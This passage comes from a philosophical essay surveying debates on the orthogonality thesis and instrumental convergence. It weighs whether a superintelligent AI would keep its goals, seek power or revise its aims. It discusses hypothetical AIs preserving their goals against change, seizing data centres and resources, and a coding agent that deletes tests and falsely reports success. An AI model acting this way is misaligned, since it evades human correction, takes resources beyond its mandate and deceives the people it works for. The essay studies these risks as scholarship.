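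Bostrom doesn't need to choose between these answers, since the man could count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense under either one. He can therefore concede much to Parfit and Kant and still keep the orthogonality thesis, as long as the thesis is about planning skill.

### Intelligence or wisdom

Wright and Sparks (2023) argue in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however well it satisfies human preferences. They start from Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. People often specify objectives badly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell would rather build machines that remain uncertain about what people want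 and keep trying to find out. Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement, but point out that people sometimes want things that are bad or pointless. They therefore want machines to assess for themselves which ends are good.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, uses "intelligence" for optimising a given goal and "wisdom" for asking whether anyone should optimise it. In one of Chang's examples, a coding agent told to clean up a code repository deletes the tests along with other inconvenient files and reports success. Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would be wise anyway, because thinking about the long term and about other people helps with almost any goal. Chang replies in part that this would make Bostrom's orthogonality thesis false. But critics of the thesis already believe it is false, so the reply assumes what it needs to show. Chang also notes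 that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter users and misuse tools. This is better evidence, though it concerns current ways of training models and not every possible kind of intelligence.

Choosing between these vocabularies would not make any machine safer. A system that turned the planet into paperclips would be just as dangerous if we called it unintelligent or unwise. The ability to judge goals weakens the instrumental convergence argument only if it comes with the abilities that would make a machine dangerous.

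### Two premises and two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that it does. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction, with two premises. The first is the "singularity claim", that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Together, these are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, since it could have almost any goal and nobody could stop it.

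Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that these readings use different senses of "intelligence". The singularity claim is about general intelligence, meaning more of what humans have. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid, even if each premise is true.

One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so anything true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a general intelligence, and that its other abilities might still limit which goals it could keep. This answer is sound, so a defender of the argument has to find a single sense of "intelligence" that makes both premises true.

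People reflect on their goals, especially when two of them conflict, and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Müller and Cannon think that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to question that goal. Standard accounts of moral responsibility assume this ability, because they require a responsible person to be able to respond to reasons for and against an action, including moral reasons. A machine with general intelligence that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains should also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them.

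Suppose instead that the intelligence in question is instrumental. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays chess and Go far better than any person and poses no threat to anyone. Müller and Cannon explain this with the idea of a "frame", everything that counts as relevant to a problem. The term comes from the "frame problem", an old difficulty in AI of specifying what a system should consider in a given situation. AlphaZero's frame is the board and the rules. An adult playing chess with a small child can step outside that frame, realise that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. She can also stop playing if something more important comes up.

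A dangerous machine would also have to leave its frame. Omohundro describes a chess computer that concludes it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might then study its opponents' psychology, and eventually consider killing them.

Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays roughly "fight and stay alive". The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon say that describing both as "problem solving" misses the difference between working within one frame and moving among many.

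Russell often says that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot that realises this has widened its frame from the coffee to its own survival, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why it should stop short of asking whether the coffee is worth fetching. They imagine "AlphaGo+++", a superintelligent system whose goal is to win at Go. According to the standard argument, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but apparently it can't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, that stabbing the opponent would hurt her, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this line between what it can and can't think arbitrary.

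Their point about frames is good, and it explains why superhuman skill at a board game is harmless. But the general is a poor example for their argument, because she redefines her problem many times, always in order to win the war, and never asks whether the war is worth winning. Bostrom's pi machine also revises its subgoals as it learns more. A wide frame may be necessary for an agent to be dangerous without being enough for it to question its final goal.

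### Considering a claim and accepting it

The line would not be arbitrary if it separated thoughts about how to win at Go from thoughts about other things. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) reaches roughly this conclusion by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible to a system that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true.

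A superintelligent Go player could consider anything that people can consider, so the claim about promises is at least weakly accessible to it. Strong accessibility also depends on whether the claim is true, because a more intelligent system should be less likely to accept a false claim, such as Häggström's example that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström argues that whether it's true that keeping a promise is better depends on what "better" means. If it means "better for winning at Go", the claim is false when all else is equal, because keeping the promise wins no extra games.

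That reading of "better" is hard to believe. People who praise promise-keeping don't mean that it helps anyone win at Go, and a system intelligent enough to follow the conversation would know that. Häggström does better when he gives the moral claims a meaning that doesn't depend on the system's goal. For example, killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The Go player could accept both claims and carry on with its plan, because neither affects its goal.

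Müller and Cannon's paper drew similar objections from several readers when one of the two posted it on an online forum. They said the orthogonality thesis is about pairing intelligence with goals and places no limit on what an agent can believe about ethics. One reader asked people to imagine learning, on excellent evidence, that everyone around them was an unconscious character in a simulation. The real human race was in prison, and would go free if white won a certain game of Go but suffer torture forever if black won. A decent person playing white might well bribe her opponent, seek power over the opponent and feel no guilt about stabbing the opponent. These thoughts are all on Müller and Cannon's list, yet she would be no less intelligent for having them. The reader offered the story only to help people imagine a mind that cares about Go and nothing else. It doesn't show that such a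 mind is possible, because the person playing white is still acting on ordinary human concern.

Another reader offered a version of AIXI as a counterexample, since it would be plainly superintelligent and would never revise its goal. Müller and Cannon replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, as their paper had already noted. This reply seems to weaken their own case. AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of general ability, so if it can't reflect on goals, a system can in principle have enormous breadth without reflection. Their claim that no notion of intelligence is both general enough to be dangerous and independent of goals therefore looks false if it covers every possible system. The example doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that the machines people can actually build will not get that breadth without some ability to reflect.

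Müller and Cannon anticipated four objections to their argument, and Häggström assesses each. The first is that intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals. Häggström rejects this because a superintelligence can do whatever people can. The second is that they might revise their goals but not act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because in AI research a system's goal is what it acts to bring about. The third is that they might not reflect on their goals even if they could. Häggström is unsure about this one, since a superintelligence would think constantly about its instrumental goals, but how often it questioned its final goal might depend on its design. The fourth is that they might reflect on their goals without revising them, which Häggström thinks is what would usually happen.

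Müller and Cannon dismiss all four suggestions because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a generally intelligent agent can change its goals. The orthogonality thesis requires only that an equally intelligent agent could keep its goals, and the fact that people sometimes revise theirs is no evidence against that.

It's also unclear whether people ever revise their final goals. One forum reader imagined a child whose parents raise him to make paperclips, and who gives it up on leaving home. The reader suggested that he may only ever have wanted to please his parents. The authors answered that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that some goals might have to stay in place for an agent to judge anything at all. This is a concession, because if they're right, much of what looks like judging ends may be judging means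 to deeper ends. But the reader's proposal is too easy to defend, because whatever aim a person abandons, someone can always suppose that she kept a deeper one.

### When moral knowledge would change a goal

Häggström allows one way reflection could reliably change a machine's goals. Three doctrines about morality would all have to be true, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are objectively true, regardless of what anyone wants. Häggström also requires a form of cognitivism on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover these truths, and a form of internalism on which any such agent who knows them must act on them. If all three hold, the paperclip machine would discover that its goal was wrong and give it up. If only realism holds, the machine might be unable to discover the moral truths. If realism and cognitivism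 hold but internalism does not, the machine could know that it was doing wrong and keep making paperclips.

These versions of cognitivism and internalism are stronger than the usual ones. Philosophers generally use "cognitivism" for the view that moral judgements express beliefs, which can be true or false. Internalists often say only that someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has *some* motive not to do it. A machine that judged it wrong to make paperclips might then have a weak motive not to make them and a much stronger motive to make them. Many philosophers could therefore accept all three doctrines in their ordinary forms without expecting intelligence to make a machine moral.

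Müller and Cannon recognise that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but say that anyone who relies on this possibility needs to argue for it. They add that the possibility would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. This is puzzling, because a machine that understands morality and pursues paperclips anyway is a clear case of high intelligence with a bad goal. They also quote Bostrom's comment that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, though that view would support it.

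They also discuss a relativist defence of the thesis, which holds that nobody can rationally reflect on final goals because any goal is as good as any other. They say a relativist who warned of "existential risk" could only mean a risk according to her own ethics, and could not discuss whether someone else's ethics was better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism, yet he argues about ethics almost every day. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who isn't a realist either but is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong.

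Even if the whole Tall Order were true, it might not protect people. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on this would have reason to turn matter into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and human bodies are unlikely to be that arrangement. He suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

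Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, with asking where a machine's goals could settle if it kept revising them. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There are also intermediate possibilities, in which reflection rules out many goals but leaves several. A forum reader gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become steadily more intelligent. They might drop some confused beliefs without coming to prefer each other's country, because their loyalties came from history and not from an argument.

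Müller and Cannon said on the forum that they assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random. That assumption is too weak to make reflection reassuring, because a process can be far from random and still have terrible results. But they were testing one argument for existential risk, and never claimed that there is no such risk. They accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

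### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström expects few revisions for the same reason that Bostrom includes goal-content integrity among the convergent instrumental goals. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it has not changed its goal yet, that standard is still which one would lead to more paperclips. That is nearly always the goal it already has.

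This argument can be used to predict which changes a machine would make to its goal, but it doesn't imply that the machine would make none. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger version, on which a system that only maximises its utility function will *never* choose an action that it predicts would alter that function. An example from Häggström shows that this is too strong. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the machine obeys, its captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain. The machine changes its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips.

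The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of the simple kind, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

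Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish "means-rationality", adopting suitable means to one's ends, from "ends-rationality", choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. They don't claim that a machine would discover better goals.

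In a critic's simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it unfinished. She was taking means to her goal on the first day, and she wasn't failing to do so on the second because she no longer had the goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she was never irrational about means.

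The critic replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it wouldn't be unless she pressed. Southan and colleagues had considered this objection in their paper. They accept that it's normally irrational to deprive oneself of the means one will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. By the time the wall goes unpainted, Marian no longer wants to paint it, so she isn't failing at any goal she still has.

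Other forum readers made the disagreement more precise by distinguishing two ways for an agent to score the future. Let V₀ be how the agent values states of the world today, V₁ and V₂ how it values them on the next two days, and s₁ and s₂ the states of the world on those two days.

Fixed standard: V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂)

Moving standard: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂)

Suppose a blue wall at the end of the second day is worth 1 to Marian now and an unfinished one is worth 0. By the fixed standard, pressing the button scores 1 and not pressing scores 0, so she should press. By the moving standard, her score depends on what she will want then. If losing the goal would leave her perfectly happy with an unfinished wall, she can score 1 either way. As one reader pointed out, an agent with the moving standard would do best to give itself goals that anything would satisfy.

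One author replied that their argument uses neither standard. Abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, and their point is only that it doesn't frustrate a goal the agent still has. The author also explained that the paper contains no prediction about what AIs will do, and that keeping a goal is usually useful and rational but not required.

The critics are right about any agent that applies the fixed standard. Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, not for it to be blue as long as she cares, and when she decides about the button, she knows that one option leaves the wall unpainted. Southan and colleagues are right that taking means to one's ends doesn't by itself require the fixed standard. Parfit's man applies such a standard when he judges Tuesday's pain by Monday's indifference. He knows what he will want by Tuesday, and most people think he ought to take that into account. Some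 goals also lapse harmlessly. Someone who wants cake usually has no reason to make sure she will still want it tomorrow.

After some discussion, both sides traced their disagreement to what it means to have a goal. One reader argued that an agent that didn't care whether its goal was achieved wouldn't really have a goal, and the author agreed that this was the issue that needed more work. Another reader suggested that AIs will probably want to protect their values because people do, and current AIs seem to as well, to some extent. The author found this plausible but pointed out that it applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Omohundro intended. They wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything people know.

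Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to reach a similar result. Even if an agent's desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve those desires. This bias is weaker than a requirement, but it can still support a forecast. Decision theory also allows an agent to change what it values. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who notes that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities while leaving its probabilities unchanged, and who finds it puzzling that the literature has neglected this.

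### Giving up the end

A related debate is about what instrumental rationality requires of someone who doesn't intend to take a step necessary for their goal. Something has clearly gone wrong, for example, when someone at a fair intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes she has to stand in line for it, but doesn't intend to stand in line (Way, *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*).

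On a "narrow-scope" reading, anyone who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary ought to intend the means. This has the objectionable consequence that if a ruler intends to stay in power, and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival, he ought to intend the killing. A weaker principle would imply only that he has *a* reason to intend it. But people often fail to do things they have some reason to do, and that is not necessarily wrong, so the weaker principle doesn't explain what is wrong at the fair.

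On the "wide-scope" reading, the requirement applies to the whole combination:

You ought to [intend the means, if you intend the end and believe that the means is necessary].

The ruler can satisfy this by intending to kill his rival, by ceasing to believe that he needs to, or by giving up the intention to stay in power. Likewise, if the pi machine believes that it can't continue without more processors, it can become coherent by trying to get them or by giving up on pi. The wide-scope requirement doesn't favour either course. This makes Southan and colleagues' claim easier to accept, since an agent that drops its end no longer has the combination the requirement forbids.

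The wide-scope reading also has problems. The philosopher Niko Kolodny asks what reason anyone has to comply with the requirement on this reading. One answer is that coherent people achieve more of what they ought to achieve, but the ruler would be coherent if he set about killing his rival. Another answer is that nobody could have intentions without complying, but it seems possible to violate the requirement, as the person at the fair does. At most, these answers give people a reason to be disposed to comply, not a reason to comply every time. Way accepts that the objections defeat the claim that people always ought to comply, and defends the weaker view that it's irrational to intend an end without intending the necessary means, even when there is no overall reason to be coherent.

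To predict what a machine would do, how it would become coherent matters more than whether it ought to be. Marian could on a whim give up her intention to paint the wall, and she would be coherent. But if she still wanted a blue wall most, the Desire-Based Theory would count this as a mistake, because her intention would no longer match her strongest desire. The same distinction applies to the pi machine. If it merely intends to compute digits, it can drop the intention without going against any preference. If it ranks every outcome by the number of digits computed, that ranking remains after it drops the intention, and giving up almost always ranks lower than continuing.

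## Intelligence as practical judgement and skilled action

The pi machine can rank every outcome because its goal can be expressed as a number. Few people could rank outcomes that way for the things they care about most, such as being a good friend. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that intelligent action usually doesn't start from a goal fixed in advance. In their view, people work out their aims as they go, or act well without consulting an aim.

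### Practical wisdom

Aristotle's doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. But suppose his patient is ninety and has cancer. Before he can look for means, he has to decide what would count as healing her: a few more months, less pain, or being able to walk to the garden. An operation might be an excellent means to the first but rule out the other two. The philosopher David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that deliberation, as Aristotle understood it, includes settling this kind of question. The Greek phrase often translated as "means" is literally "the things towards the end", and these can include what the end consists in.

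Aristotle's word for good practical judgement is *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. It depends on seeing what matters in a particular case, which takes experience, and he said that young people can be good at geometry without having it. He distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, which is admirable if the goal is good and villainous if it is bad. Bostrom's "intelligence" is close to cleverness. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and being good. The orthogonality thesis is therefore false of practical wisdom by definition, but this does not make a machine that is merely clever any safer.

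A practically wise agent would still want some power. Aristotle wrote that people use friends, wealth and political power as instruments for doing fine things, and that a generous person needs money to give away. He also thought that people can act well without ruling land and sea. Part of practical wisdom is judging how much is enough, so on this view the agent would seek moderate resources and then stop.

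A defender of the means-end view can reply that the doctor already had a goal, something like "whatever this patient would value most", and was only unsure what it involved. An agent can maximise expected utility while uncertain about its own objective, and Russell wants machines to work roughly this way. The reply succeeds if there was already a right answer for the doctor to discover, but it fails if he and his patient decided the answer by talking it over, because then there was no existing ranking for him to be uncertain about.

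### Skill, plans and robots

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought experts mostly don't deliberate. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as getting there quickly, and uses it to decide what to pay attention to. An expert approaching a bend on a wet road feels that she is going too fast and eases off the accelerator. In their account, reasoning from a chosen goal is a middle stage that experts move beyond.

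The brothers tested this on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This test of one player suggests at most that good moves don't need conscious calculation. Years of winning and losing had shaped Kaplan's intuitions, so an observer could still predict many of his moves by asking what would win. Dreyfus also accepted that experts deliberate in unfamiliar situations. Such an expert would seek power by habit only where experience had taught her to, but she could return to means-end reasoning whenever she faced something new.

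Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what happens when people do have plans. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system assigned them a plan based on the job they had chosen, and treated whatever it could detect, such as a button press, as a step in that plan. It couldn't detect their conversation, so when they misunderstood an instruction it often carried on as if nothing was wrong. Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action but don't determine it. A canoeist above some rapids may plan to keep left and then pass between two rocks. Once she is in the rapids she responds to the current, and the purpose of the plan is to put her in a good position to do so.

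Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, who co-created the General Problem Solver, replied in 1993 that symbolic programs can also sense their surroundings and adjust. Suchman found that plans control behaviour only loosely, which is compatible with having a fixed goal. Her canoeist still wants to reach the bottom of the rapids alive. Applied to power-seeking, her finding predicts that a machine would improvise. It might take opportunities to gain power as they came up without ever following a long secret plan.

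Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, removed the central plan. From the mid-1980s he built robots out of layers, each of which connected sensors directly to movement. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. One of his laboratory's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices, although no part of it represented the goal of doing so. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

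An observer can still say that Herbert's goal was to collect cans, and can predict much of what it did from that goal. But the goal gives no reason to predict that Herbert would look for a faster processor, because Herbert had no way of discovering that one would help. The weakness of this design is that it suits only a limited range of tasks. In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that many human activities need concepts and reasoning that such robots lack. A rival that could look ahead would beat them at any task that required looking ahead.

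### Grietzer's account of practices

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, applies to agents that do look ahead. Grietzer claims that rational people have practices rather than goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't have goals either. Grietzer borrows the term "practices" from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

A practice is a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. It holds together because actions that score well by its standards reliably lead to more actions that score well. Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who tried to explain what good mathematics is. Tao listed qualities such as elegance, rigour and clear exposition. He noticed that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in the others, and guessed that the qualities might all be signs of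 a single, more general one. Grietzer sides with Tao rather than with someone who thinks in terms of means and ends, who might conclude from the same observation that the general quality is just a useful means to more theorems.

People devoted to a practice further it by taking part in it well, which Grietzer sums up as "promote x x-ingly". They promote mathematics mathematically and kindness kindly, and the adverb limits the means they use. A scientist who wanted only to spread the truth, and who was sure of her theory, might use bribery, fraud or slander to get it accepted. One who promotes science scientifically submits a paper and lets other scientists judge it. If the theory is wrong, the second approach does much less damage, because other scientists can reject the theory before it shapes the field.

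Acting x-ingly has to be a reasonably effective way of getting more x in future, so not every x qualifies. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. For example, someone who dreams of great acting could first become president of the United States, since famous directors would then want to work with her. She could also start in a regional theatre, act well, and attract better and better directors. The second route brings her less general influence, but it provides what an actor needs.

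### Mathematics done mathematically

Suppose one machine maximises the number of theorems proved, while another promotes mathematics mathematically. An earlier post by Grietzer, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, contains a rule for agents of the second kind:

score of an action = f(its quality) + g(expected total quality of the agent's later actions)

Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. In an invented example where those limits are 10 and 3, the two machines might face the following choices.

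| Action | Quality now (at most 10) | Later quality (at most 3) | Score | Expected theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a deep theorem | 9 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Rework the field's foundations | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 60 |
| List trivial sums, such as 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 million |
| Seize a data centre to prove more | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 billion |

The theorem counter seizes the data centre. The other machine reworks the foundations, accepting slightly less impressive work today so that later work will be better. It can know that the data centre would yield a billion theorems, but even a trillion would add at most 3 points, and seizing a building isn't good mathematics. Its frame, in Müller and Cannon's sense, can therefore be as wide as the theorem counter's even though not every means is open to it.

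The limits aren't enough to make the machine safe, though. Suppose it is stuck, and the best mathematics it can do today scores 1 now and 1 later. The rule still favours seizing the data centre, which scores 3. For mathematics, Grietzer uses a stricter condition in *After Orthogonality*, under which the agent chooses only among mathematical actions. The two-part rule is for qualities such as kindness, which apply to everything an agent does, and the same problem could arise there whenever all the kind options are poor.

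The stricter condition requires a boundary between mathematics and other activities. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI is doing it when it opens a programming console or "harvests Earth for compute". Grietzer thinks that practices have natural boundaries, and that work outside them, such as building offices for mathematicians, belongs to "support practices". But support practices can be dangerous too. A marriage-therapist AI might treat a couple on Mars with great tact while stripping the Earth for computing power to treat them better. Grietzer answers that agents should carry out every practice kindly, honestly and carefully. The mathematical machine's safety therefore depends on its kindness as well as its devotion to mathematics.

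### Redescription and competition

One can describe any behaviour as maximising something by giving a value of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Grietzer accepts this, and the rule above is already a utility function, though an unusual one. If two complete histories of the world differ only in whether the agent told a certain lie, a consequentialist in Grietzer's sense gives them almost the same value, while an agent that promotes honesty honestly gives them very different values.

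Readers argued about the same point under *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs*, a forum post from 2025. One said that anything that makes decisions implies a utility function. Another answered that this is true only in a boring sense, because some behaviour doesn't maximise any utility function over *states of the world*, except one that values all states equally. For example, a robot might be able to stay where it is or move among three rooms, but always move clockwise. If it valued some rooms more than others, it would do better to go to the best one and stay there. We can describe it as a maximiser only by saying that it values moving.

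That redescription is harmless, but it no longer supports the usual prediction. A robot that values each clockwise move as it makes it has no reason to protect itself. It would have a reason if it also wanted to make as many moves as possible over its lifetime. Grietzer similarly argues that an AI that maximises its lifetime transparency could have reason to seize power so that nobody could modify it to be less transparent.

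*Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs* asked what would happen if someone tried to build an AI that was a loyal friend and got one with a slightly different trait. Such an AI might plan a birthday party much as a consequentialist would, but only because that is what a friend does. One reader replied that more power would make the AI more able to behave virtuously, and that even an AI that valued being an equal partner could seize control and force everyone to be equal. Another reader objected that such an AI would be *optimising for* virtue instead of doing the virtuous thing. The author thought both kinds of agent were conceivable. Only the kind that puts its present conduct first gives a reason to expect restraint.

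One objection is that an agent that restrains itself may lose to one that doesn't. Grietzer replies that optimisers also face risks. A government that funds a secret police force to defend democracy may be taken over by it, and an AI that builds powerful subsystems to serve its goal runs a similar risk. But Grietzer claims only that practices are competitive in ordinary circumstances, and gives an exception in which a billionaire offers mathematics $100 billion if the mathematician Jacob Lurie will do some long division by hand. A struggle with a ruthless rival over computer chips is also unusual, so the objection still largely holds in the situations that matter most.

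The formula also permits some bad practices. Conquest seems to meet the material efficacy condition, since an army that conquers well gains land and soldiers for further conquests. A reader of the essay on The Gradient's newsletter asked what a machine's own form of excellence would be. The reader suggested that if a machine's nature is to optimise, then under the formula it should "optimize optimization optimally", which rules out nothing. An agent that promotes mathematics mathematically would seek whatever resources good mathematics brings it, whereas one that promotes conquest through conquest would seek power directly.

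### What someone like me would do

A simpler explanation is that mathematicians don't seize data centres because it isn't the sort of thing mathematicians do. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory of human action on explanations like this. It models the mind as something like a large language model, a program that learns to predict how text continues. In effect, a person predicts what someone like her would do, and then does it.

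The theory contrasts two ways of deciding. A rational chooser picks the option with the highest expected value. Someone guided by appropriateness asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. These questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen.

In one example from Leibo and colleagues, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The model contains no number for how much she values apples or Bob's friendship. If there were a plate instead of the banana, she wouldn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because her network would already have learned it.

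Expected-value reasoning is then one social norm among others. Economists and managers learn to reason this way, and their colleagues penalise them when they don't. Other experts may work differently. The Hadza of Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows, yet their expert bow makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. When researchers interviewed them, most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

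Leibo and colleagues grant that an observer could describe a master craftsman as minimising the number of steps in a job. They prefer their own description because it requires a single mechanism and no utility function. But it isn't obviously simpler, since the trained network now contains everything that a utility function would have specified. And if any habit counts as maximising something, a perfect maximiser can equally count as someone completing the pattern "what a maximiser does". Choosing between the descriptions would require cases in which they predict different behaviour.

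The theory implies that power-seeking depends on the role the AI is playing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that fears of "deeply alien instrumental goals" made sense when researchers expected powerful AI to come from rational calculation or reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. One old worry was that a cleaning robot would throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers because nobody had put phones in its reward function. Someone can now tell a system based on a language model to behave as a human janitor would. According to the paper, the failures of such systems are more like forgetting which part they are playing.

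This is a good answer to the worry that a machine won't understand what people mean, but a weaker one to Bostrom's argument, in which the machine may understand and not care. Developers have also come to rely much more on reinforcement learning since 2024, which weakens the contrast with older designs. Some roles also involve seeking power. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent whose context states that the goal is to maximise quarterly profits. Its network fills in what profit-maximisers do, which could include acquiring resources and outmanoeuvring rivals. Language models are also trained on fiction, where machines that seize power are common.

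Competition makes the theory harder to distinguish from the rational-choice account it was supposed to replace. A company whose managers follow custom may lose to one whose managers calculate which action best serves their goals. The first company's managers can respond by adopting calculation as their norm, but they would then behave much like rational choosers.

### What an artefact's end requires

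Practical wisdom is a concept from Aristotle's ethics, but Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's physics and metaphysics to explain instrumental goals in machines that may have no judgement. For Aristotle, an oak has ends of its own, such as growing and reproducing, while a bed has only the end that its makers and users give it. Fourie treats AI systems as complicated artefacts like the bed.

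Such an end makes some things necessary, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A house must have bricks and beams, and a bed must be stable and roughly flat. Fourie argues that acquiring resources can become necessary in the same way if training rewards long-range planning and the finished system runs where resources are scarce, even though no designer asked for it. Other instrumental behaviour arises by accident, as when someone goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet a man who owes him money. A training method, a user's request and a piece of infrastructure can also interact in a way that nobody intended.

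Fourie concludes that instrumental goals aren't bugs that engineers can remove, and that people should manage them instead, for example by shortening the period over which a system plans. The advice is sensible, but it seems to conflict with the claim that engineers can't remove these goals. If a system that plans over a shorter period no longer needs to acquire resources, its designers have removed that goal, at least in that system.

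Hypothetical necessity also explains less than the instrumental convergence argument needs. A bed needs a stable frame, but it doesn't need every plank in the workshop. The pi machine needs some electricity, but a second data centre would only let it calculate more digits. On Fourie's account, we can therefore expect systems to tend to secure what their ends require, but we have no reason to expect them to go on accumulating. Even the first expectation needs further support, because a thing can need something without seeking it, as a house needs bricks. Fourie's account is close to Thorstad's Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help a system achieve its goals. Whether a machine pursues them depends on what its training has taught it to do.

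## Intelligence as learning, ability or understanding without goals

A machine can learn a great deal from training without learning to pursue goals. Some researchers define intelligence as efficient learning, a range of abilities, or understanding. On these definitions, one machine can be far more intelligent than another without having any goals of its own. The instrumental convergence argument then needs the extra premise that highly intelligent machines will also be goal-directed.

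### Efficiency in learning

A program may play chess very well because its makers wrote their knowledge of chess into it or because it practised on millions of games, but its skill at chess doesn't show that it could learn anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) therefore distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

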